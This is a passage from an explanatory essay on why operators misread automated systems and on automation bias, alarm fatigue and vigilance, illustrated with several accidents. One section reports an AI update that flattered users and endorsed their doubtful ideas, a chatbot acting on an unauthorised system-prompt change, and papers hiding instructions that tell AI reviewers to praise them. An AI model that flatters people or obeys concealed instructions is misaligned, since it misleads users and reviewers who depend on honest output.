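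Automation is most likely to surprise operators when it acts without an immediately preceding instruction, their mental model of it has gaps, and the interface gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews notice and correct most of these surprises before they cause harm, which also makes the underlying defect easy to dismiss. When Woods and Sarter confronted designers with such breakdowns, a common reply was that the system had "performed as designed". That was often true, but a system can follow its specification exactly and still leave the operator unable to tell what it is doing.

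Four well-documented accidents show how this happens, each through a different defect in the interface.

### Three Mile Island: a light that showed the command

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed to reduce it. The reactor shut itself down and the pressure fell. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open.

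When the valve's indicator light in the control room went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the accident found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The valve had stayed open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes the system lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity.

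Some of the other instruments also gave the operators inadequate or misleading information while alarms rang and warning lights flashed, according to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor and judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. Steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water into this tank, so its level looked high while the reactor was losing water. The operators cut back the emergency pumps for fear of overfilling. The pipe beyond the relief valve was unusually hot, which might have revealed the leak, but the valve had been leaking slightly for some time and the operators were used to a hot pipe. Someone arriving for the next shift closed a backup valve, but by then the core was badly damaged, and about half of it melted.

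The President's Commission found that the plant had added the misleading light as a safety improvement after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. The plant presumably wired the light to the signal because that was easier than sensing the valve's position. Before then, the control room had no light for the valve, and the operators would arguably have been more suspicious without one.

The light contributed to the reactor's destruction, but the stuck valve would have remained a minor fault if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. The commission also blamed their training, which had never specifically covered the danger of the cooling water reaching its boiling point, although this appeared to have happened at the plant the year before. After the accident, the NRC required plants to show directly whether relief valves were open and how close the cooling water was to boiling.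 Operators also got much more practice on simulators, and plant owners had to review the design of their control rooms.

### Therac-25: settings on the screen but not in the machine

The Therac-25, a software-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in 1993. The two accidents at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, are the clearest examples of a screen that did not match what the machine was doing.

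The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which had to be in the beam's path to protect the patient. On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that the prescription called for electrons, moved the cursor up and changed the letter to "e". The other entries were correct, so the operator pressed Return quickly to move past them. The screen now showed the right treatment and a message that the beam was ready.

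But the software had already begun setting up the machine from the first entry. The magnets took about eight seconds to adjust, and if the operator finished an edit within that time, the screen changed but some of the machine's settings did not. The operator turned on the beam, which struck the patient at X-ray strength with no target in the way. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain, and its dose display showed an underdose. Operators at the site were used to minor stoppages, so this one pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, and investigators later estimated that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000. The patient died five months after the treatment.

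The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the fault. Three weeks later the same thing happened with the same operator to a second patient, who died within a month. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. It occurred only when the operator worked quickly, so a slow, careful tester would never have found a fault that a skilled operator was almost bound to trigger.

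Operators had complained about having to enter the same settings twice, so the manufacturer made entry faster by letting them confirm existing values with the Return key. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, calls it unrealistic to assume that operators would check each value before pressing the key. In the Tyler accidents, though, checking would not have helped, because the values on the screen were correct. An operator who can see only the screen cannot tell when the machine is set differently.

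The manufacturer first told hospitals to remove the cursor key and tape over the switch. US regulators judged this insufficient. The final changes included an independent circuit that could cut off the beam, a sensor for the position of the equipment in the beam's path, and error messages in plain words. The circuit mattered most, since Leveson notes that an earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same software flaws but its hardware protections kept them from hurting anyone. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson still found safety-critical systems in which an operator could turn off an alarm and the next operator could not see that it was off.

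### USS John S. McCain: control that moved to another station

On 21 August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* was approaching the crowded Singapore Strait before dawn. One sailor was controlling both steering and speed from a touchscreen station. The captain saw the sailor struggling and ordered a second sailor, at the neighbouring station, to take over speed. During the change, they accidentally transferred the steering as well.

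The helmsman soon reported that he had lost steering. The steering still worked, but from the other station, and neither sailor knew it. The transfer had also returned the rudder to the centre. The ship had needed a little right rudder to hold its course, so it now began to turn left. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the second sailor's control was connected to only one of the two propeller shafts. The left shaft slowed while the right one kept driving at full speed for about another minute, which tightened the turn. The destroyer crossed into the path of the tanker *Alnic MC*, and the two ships collided about three minutes after the helmsman's report, killing ten sailors.

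The crew had been steering in a backup mode in which one station could take control without confirmation from the other. Several of the sailors on watch were on loan from a cruiser with a different steering system, so their mental model of the steering fitted that ship.

People who cite this accident tend to blame the touchscreens. *Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) says that controls buried in digital menus led to unintended actions and delayed responses, and also mentions inadequate training. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the collision, agreed that the touchscreen design made errors more likely, but named the Navy's poor oversight as the probable cause because it had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. Ranking oversight above design seems only partly right to me. The same crew might have lost track of control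 on a panel of switches, but control through a lever fixed at one station would have been much harder to transfer by accident.

In 2019 the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles back on the destroyers that had this touchscreen system, after a survey in which sailors strongly preferred them. Goedicke and colleagues propose going further, with switches and levers that move by themselves whenever the automation changes a setting, like the motorised sliders on some sound-mixing desks. If such a control follows the machine's actual state rather than the command, it cannot show one state while the machine is in another. The idea has only reached early prototypes, and nobody has yet shown that it reduces errors.

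### Boeing 737 MAX: a function the pilots had not heard of

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to make the plane feel like its predecessor. MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

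On 29 October 2018 the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave a false reading. According to the reconstruction by Barshi, Degani and colleagues in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, the crew's confusion began before MCAS activated. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, a warning that the wing is about to lose its lift. Seconds later, alerts reported that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The crew had to work out which side was right while the column kept shaking. The captain called for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer had trouble finding it, and there is no evidence that they completed it.

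The pilots then retracted the flaps, a normal step after take-off. This armed MCAS without their knowledge, and it began to push the nose down. On a 737, pulling back on the column normally stops the stabiliser if it is moving the nose down. Boeing had disabled that cut-off for MCAS, because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling. Pulling back therefore stopped the autopilot from moving the stabiliser but did not stop MCAS, and the pilots could not see which of the two was moving it. As with the bank's PAUSED button, the behaviour was completely predictable to the designer but looked random to the pilot.

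The captain countered MCAS with a thumb switch 21 times and kept the aircraft flying, but never told the first officer what he was doing. After the captain handed over control, the first officer used the switch too little, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The manual was only part of the problem, because knowing about a function is of limited use to operators who lack the time or the physical means to counter it. Boeing described the failure and how to stop it in a bulletin the following month, but on 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. Barshi and colleagues write that its crew "supposedly knew about MCAS". The crew switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, but at the aircraft's high speed they could not turn the heavy manual wheel meant to replace it. When they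 restored electric power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide, and the US authorities let it fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Boeing also made the alert for disagreeing sensors work on every aircraft, and pilots now train for MCAS failures in a simulator. Most of these changes limit what the machine can do when the crew misunderstands it, which is safer than relying on every crew to understand it.

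### The same failures in learned systems

After all four accidents, engineers could list the relevant states and identify the one the interface had hidden. Nobody can list the states of a large neural network this way. But operators also misread learned systems because they can't see ordinary facts about the software around the model, such as which version is running, and these are much easier to display.

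Operators can misread a machine when an update changes its behaviour without their knowledge. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. The product's name and interface stayed the same. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and afterwards admitted that it had not announced the change in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Users discovered the change from the model's odd behaviour, as pilots discover a mode change. OpenAI promised to announce such updates in future, but announcements help only the users who read them.

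A score can also change its meaning while the model stays the same. From March 2020 until the autumn of 2024, US credit files did not record missed payments on federal student loans, because the government first paused the payments and then granted a year's grace. After the records resumed, more than two million borrowers lost over 100 points from their credit scores in the first three months of 2025, according to researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Many of them had presumably been in difficulty for some time. A loan clerk who saw a score of 700 in 2023 could not tell from the screen that it left out trouble repaying federal student loans, which a 700 in 2019 or 2025 would have reflected.

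Finally, a language model can act on instructions that its user never sees. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began to bring up violence against white South Africans in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The company then published its system prompts so that outsiders could check them. Instructions can also be hidden in the documents that a user gives the model. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers contained concealed instructions for AI tools to review them favourably, some in white text on a white background. A reviewer who gave such a paper to a language model would not have seen all the text that the model processed. Nikkei's count does not show how often the trick worked. An AI agent has more chances to pick up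 such text and act on it, because it takes many steps between human checks.

Degani and Heymann's test is still useful here if designers apply it to the settings around the model: its version, threshold, input data and instructions. A loan desk fails the test if a score of 30 meant a 4 per cent chance of default last month and means 9 per cent today, because the clerk sees the same score in two situations that need different decisions. Showing the current default rate beside the score would remove that ambiguity without requiring an explanation of the model's internals.

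## Why do people stop checking a machine that is usually right?

Clerks who have seen hundreds of sensible scores often stop reading the default rate printed beside them. Psychologists have identified three causes. Vigilance decline is the fading of attention during a long watch in which little happens. Complacency means checking the automation less often than its error rate and the stakes require, typically because other work needs attention. Automation bias means following the machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Managers need to know which cause is involved because a rest break may help a tired watcher but is little use to a busy clerk who has decided that the score is good enough.

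### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, British airmen searched for German submarines by watching radar screens on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, yet they missed more submarines as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps and report the rare double steps. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of such research, reports that detection fell by about 10 per cent after the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Many later experiments have found the same decline.

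Researchers still dispute why watchers report fewer signals over time. Like the bank's software, a human watcher has a threshold for raising a flag. A watcher who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling them from the background, or may have raised the threshold, in which case false alarms fall too. *Vigilance and Target Detection* favours the threshold explanation for most tasks, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are. It finds that watchers become worse at detecting signals only in very demanding tasks, such as spotting faint signals in a fast stream. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of 75 years of this research, considers a third possibility, that the watcher has looked away or is daydreaming. In the data, this is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two.

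Performance does not decline over time in every monitoring task. In some experiments, people who watched many sources at once got little or no worse over several hours, although they missed many signals throughout. In another, several hundred practice trials made detection automatic, and performance stayed steady. Bainbridge's half-hour limit is therefore a rule of thumb for dull visual tasks rather than for all supervision.

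Even a fresh and attentive person misses things that seldom appear. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for weapons and tools in simulated X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the bags contained one, but 30 per cent when only one bag in a hundred did. People miss extremely rare items even more often. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a smartphone game about airport screening found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

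Professionals also miss things more often when they are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12 per cent. The later session was obviously a test, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found a similar effect of rarity in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*.

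A reviewer who checks a good model is searching for rare targets, because the model seldom makes mistakes. Suppose the luggage figures applied here. If a model makes 500 errors in 1,000 cases, the reviewer misses 7 per cent of them, and 35 get through. If engineers improve the model until it makes only 10 errors, the reviewer misses 30 per cent, and 3 get through. The model's errors have fallen by a factor of fifty, but the errors that get through have fallen by a factor of only about twelve. That is still a large gain, but anyone who assumed the reviewer would still catch 93 per cent of errors would have expected fewer than one to get through.

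### Having something else to do

Operators at work usually have several tasks, whereas people in laboratory studies usually only have to watch. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed in 1993 how much this difference matters. Their participants kept a simulated aircraft on target with a joystick and managed its fuel, while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes the automation failed to correct a fault, and the participant had to notice and step in. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

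After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. But other participants, who had only the gauges to watch, detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability was constant. This makes simple gullibility an unlikely explanation. People with several tasks seem to have moved their attention to the ones that visibly needed it, and they had no reason to move it back while the machine kept behaving the same way.

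An organisation that tests its reviewers in a quiet room with nothing else to do may overestimate how many errors they will catch at work. Developers also divide their attention when they approve a coding tool's permission prompts while working on another task.

### Letting the machine decide

Complacency concerns how often people check a machine, but Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick wanted to know what people do with its advice when the correct information is on the same screen. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes in detail their best-known experiment, published in 1999. Eighty students flew eight short flights in a simple simulator. They had to follow a moving target and respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these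 students that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid gave no alert on six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41 per cent), while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18 (3 per cent). On another six events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges or map. Students followed this wrong advice an average of 3.92 times (65 per cent), and only one student never followed it.

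The students underrated the aid, estimating that it alerted them to about 81 per cent of events when it alerted them to 94 per cent. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task tended to make more errors of both kinds, which suggests that they treated checking as the machine's job. Overall, the aid raised correct responses from 83.7 to 88.7 out of 100. It led to errors that unaided students hardly ever made, but it prevented more errors than it caused. It would do more harm than good if the new errors were much more serious than the ones it prevented.

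The participants were students with little at stake, so the exact rates are weak evidence of what would happen in a cockpit or a hospital. The direction of the effect is better supported. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies from health care, aviation and other fields in 2012 and found that wrong advice from a decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. Ethical Psychology (2026), a blog that summarises the review, calls the effect robust.

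### Is attention the common cause?

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. An operator who trusts a machine and has other work to do looks at the raw information less often. The operator then misses problems that the machine does not flag and follows advice that the information would have contradicted. When nothing goes wrong, the operator takes this as a sign that the machine needs little checking, and checks even less. A noticeable failure can make the operator check more again for a while.

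Eye movements support part of this account. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median reader detected 71 per cent of cancers, but only 39 per cent when the AI wrongly indicated that there was nothing to find. Readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time when the prompts were wrong.

Parasuraman and Manzey discuss operators who looked at all the information they needed and still followed wrong advice. They also attribute this to a lapse of attention, in which people look at a reading without taking it in. Another explanation is that people take the reading in but give the machine's advice more weight. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes "weak" automation bias, in which users do not consult contrary evidence that is readily available, from the "strong" form, in which they know of the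 evidence and follow the machine anyway. A clearer display might help with the weak form but is less likely to help with the strong form, because those users already know the evidence.

Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" for similar reasons. The term implies that the user trusts the machine too much, which leads managers to order more training. But several mechanisms can produce the same error. A clerk who approves a bad loan after a low risk score may trust the score, may be too tired to read the file, or may have read it and found it ambiguous.

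### When skipping the check makes sense

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers were wrong to infer complacency from missed failures. An operator with several instruments can look at only one at a time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when an error occurs. To demonstrate complacency, researchers must first work out how often the operator should check, then show that the operator checks less often.

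How often someone should check depends on what it costs and what it saves. A check pays the operator only if

*e* × *c* × *L* > *k*,

where *e* is the chance that the output is wrong, *c* is the chance that the check catches the error, *L* is the loss avoided by catching it and *k* is the cost of the check.

Suppose a model makes 1 error in 1,000 decisions, a check catches 80 per cent of errors, and each error caught saves 500 dollars. A check then saves 0.001 × 0.8 × 500 = 0.40 dollars on average. If the check takes a dollar's worth of the operator's time, it loses 60 cents on average. At these values, checking is worthwhile only if the model makes more than 1 error in 400 decisions.

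If an error costs 50,000 dollars, the same check saves 40 dollars on average and is well worth a dollar. But if the loss falls on somebody else, such as an applicant whom the bank wrongly turns away, the operator still spends a dollar's worth of time and effort and gains none of the 40 dollars. It is then reasonable for the operator not to check. The operator is responding to the costs as the organisation has arranged them, though a manager might call this complacency. A lecture on vigilance would not change those costs.

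The calculation assumes that the operator knows the error rate, but operators seldom do. An operator who has checked 300 outputs and found no errors can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 100. At 1 in 100, the check in the 500-dollar example saves 4 dollars instead of 40 cents and is worth making. The error rate can also rise, for example through model drift, and an operator who has stopped checking may not find out. Occasional checks help the operator estimate the rate and notice when it changes, a benefit that the formula leaves out.

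Few experiments have set the standard that Moray and Inagaki asked for. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts to do so by assigning penalties to the ways people divide their attention in a flight simulation. In its model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, and participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it in a way that carried a higher penalty. This is some evidence of inefficiency. But this conclusion depends on the penalties the modeller chooses, and under the simple formula above, a lower error rate does justify fewer checks.

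### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Organisations can also teach operators not to check. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

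The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, in which people would have been too slow, but in this war Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

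John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's study of the operators' role, traced the accidents to decisions made long before the war. Tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army had neither fixed the problem nor prepared crews for it. Hawley described a culture in which crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. Their training was mostly routine drills, which gave them little practice in judging when the system was wrong. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, the Army's abuse of automation had encouraged operators to misuse it.

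People often cite these deaths as a case of automation bias, which is only partly fair to the Tornado's crew or to the soldiers who fired. The battery queried the aircraft's identification transponder and got no reply, apparently because the transponder was not working. The soldiers had very little time to decide and few other sources of information. More sceptical soldiers might have held fire, but only by doubting the system when their one independent check seemed to confirm it.

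### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Researchers can plant wrong machine-learning outputs among right ones and see who notices. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each image they saw a category that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

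| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the experiment did not compare these results with reading without AI, so part of the drop may have occurred because some of the cases with wrong suggestions were harder. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, and that the study therefore measures how radiologists respond to what they believe is algorithmic advice.

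In another study, very experienced readers seemed unaffected by the AI's mistakes. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans in which AI had marked harmless features as suspected aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. With so few readers at each level, the study is weak evidence about experts in general.

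Experience does not always help people catch a machine's errors. When Mosier, Skitka and Susan Heers tested professional pilots in a simulator in the 1990s, the more experienced pilots were less likely to notice the automation's failures. A plausible reason for the difference from radiology is that experienced radiologists have read thousands of scans themselves, while experienced pilots have learned, in part, that the automation nearly always works.

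### Language models and "cognitive surrender"

Most older aids gave an alarm or a category, whereas a language model answers almost any question, in prose that is equally fluent whether or not the answer is correct. In 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Their paper *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports three experiments in which 1,372 people answered short reasoning problems whose obvious answers were wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly.

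Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the problems. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without a chatbot when it answered correctly, and 15 points less accurate when it answered incorrectly. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though many of the answers they adopted were wrong. Combining payment for correct answers with immediate feedback reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

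"Surrender" may be too strong a word for some of this behaviour. The problems were short and wrong answers had little consequence for the participants, so by Moray and Inagaki's standard it could be reasonable to accept a quick answer from a usually reliable source. The rise in confidence is harder to defend, because someone who knowingly skips a check should be less sure of the answer.

Doctors have more at stake in their daily work. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with ChatGPT recommendations they could choose to consult. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the others. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

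*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies of people working with AI in fields such as health care, law and public administration. The studies differ too much in their tasks and error rates to give a single figure for how often people follow wrong advice. Two of the more dependable findings in this field are that people follow some wrong advice and that they tend to miss rare targets. How strongly they do so depends on their expertise and their other tasks.

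### Do warnings, training or accountability help?

Telling people to pay attention is the easiest remedy but one of the least effective. Mackworth found that urging people to pay close attention made no difference to the decline in their performance, whereas a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on how they were doing reduced or removed it.

Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies for automation bias on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Three made no difference: telling students that they *must* verify the aid's advice, adding the word "Verify" to every message, and giving them a partner who was also responsible for monitoring. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced only one of them, following wrong advice. Trained students did this 2.59 times out of 6 on average, against 3.84 for students with the ordinary instructions, but they missed just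 as many problems when the aid gave no alert. This makes sense, because receiving advice at least reminds people to check it, and they get no such reminder when the aid gives no alert.

Seeing an aid fail may teach people more than being told that it can. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey showed some participants wrong diagnoses from an aid during training and only told others that these could occur. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but some of them still followed a wrong one.

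It is particularly hard to get people to find more rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists attempts by Wolfe and others, including slowing searchers' responses and adding a second searcher. Only inserting bursts of trials with many targets and feedback worked, and it also produced more false alarms. The bursts probably lowered searchers' threshold for reporting a target without making them better at telling one from a harmless object.

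The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. Pilots' own accounts were also a poor guide to what they had checked, since they tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. In a later experiment with students, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that accountability reduced errors if the students had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not if they had to justify only their tracking or their speed.

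Making people put more effort into verification is more promising than most of these measures. Romeo and Conti conclude that such effort reduces complacency towards wrong recommendations, while explanations from the AI are often insufficient. But the effort has to go into checking suggestions rather than rejecting them. In a 2025 experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues, 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in an image-labelling task, and some had to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong. Those people accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because agreeing was less work than disagreeing. A bank creates the same incentive if it requires clerks to justify a decision in writing only when they go against the score.

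## Why do people ignore a machine that is right?

A clerk who follows wrong scores may also dismiss correct warnings, for two main reasons. When a problem is rare, most alarms about it are false, and people who get used to dismissing false alarms dismiss true ones too. People who see a machine make a mistake may also abandon it, even when their own judgement is worse than the machine's.

### Why most alarms can be false

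Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is a real problem. A detector catches 99 per cent of the problems and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the harmless cases. In 100,000 cases there are 100 problems, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless cases. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms are real, or 9 per cent. In general,

*share of alarms that are real* = *b* × *h* / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*),

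where *b* is the base rate, *h* is the share of problems the detector catches and *f* is its false-alarm rate.

If engineers reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, there are about 100 false alarms, and about half of all alarms are real. Catching every problem instead of 99 per cent of them would add only one true alarm. When problems are rare, the false-alarm rate therefore matters far more to the person who hears the alarms than the share of problems caught.

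A higher threshold would also reduce false alarms, but it would cause more misses, which a designer may have personal reasons to avoid. A miss can lead to an inquiry into who set the threshold, while a false alarm wastes half a minute of a stranger's time. If fear of blame makes a miss seem 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the loan desk's rule puts the threshold at a risk of about 1 in 1,000. In this example, that means flagging a case of average risk.

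Setting a low threshold out of caution can mean that people deal with fewer problems. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent but catches only 94 per cent of problems. If people can't tell true alarms from false ones and respond only as often as the alarms are right, they would deal with about 9 of the 100 problems at the low threshold and 46 at the high one.

### The cry-wolf effect

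Many people respond to alarms roughly as often as the alarms are true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The rest responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none. Psychologists call the tendency to respond less after false alarms the cry-wolf effect.

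Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell which alarms are true. If 75 per cent are true, a person who responds to a random 75 per cent makes the right choice 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 per cent of the time, while a person who responds to all of them is right 75 per cent of the time. Similarly, if only 25 per cent are true, a person would be right more often by ignoring them all. But ignoring them all is reasonable only if missing a true alarm does no more harm than responding to a false one, which is rarely true of fire alarms.

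Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how people respond to alarms they can check. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant and decided whether to rework containers that an alarm system had flagged. The detector was equally good for everyone, but the researchers varied how common bad containers were, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10 to 90 per cent.

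In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. Of the 35 people who had at most half true alarms, 16 ignored more than 90 per cent of alarms. In the second experiment, participants could check the underlying data, which took about eight seconds. Almost nobody ignored many alarms, even when only 10 per cent were true. The group with 10 per cent true alarms made the right decision on 98 per cent of alarms, compared with 82 per cent for the group with 70 per cent true alarms. The second group did worse because its members more often acted on alarms without checking.

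Checking took time from the participants' other task, and they got less done on it than people in the first experiment. A longer checking procedure did not bring back the cry-wolf effect, but the benefit of checking depended on how much other work people had.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Nurses in intensive care can check an alarm by looking at the patient, but they have a lot of other work. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86 to 99.5 per cent of alarms from patient monitors were false and nurses had to respond to 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. At 30 seconds each, 400 alarms would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. So many alarms make nurses less responsive, and this alarm fatigue leads some of them to ignore alarms or turn them off.

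Estimates of the share of false alarms vary widely. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study in which 70.8 per cent of alarms were valid and another in which only 16.9 per cent properly signalled a change in the patient or a fault in a machine. Part of the difference may come from how the studies define a false alarm. If a patient's heart rate crosses the limit and returns to normal within seconds, the alarm is correct but requires no action. The share of alarms that need action probably matters more for alarm fatigue than the share that are technically correct.

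*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive care nurses responded ineffectively to 61 per cent of alarms, for example by silencing or ignoring them or responding late. After the nurses received a manual on managing alarms, the figure was still 53 per cent. Some of these responses may have been sensible, since an experienced nurse can often recognise a false alarm. But a wrong guess can have severe consequences. According to *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, the US Food and Drug Administration has reported 566 alarm-related deaths.

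### A machine-learned sepsis alert

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, can kill quickly, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes medical-records software, supplies hospitals with a machine-learned model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The first version, released in 2018, did badly in outside tests. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reviews an evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays in which a widely used commercial model caught 33 per cent of cases and 12 per cent of its alerts were right. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined the Epic model's alerts in two emergency departments and found a median warning time of zero minutes.

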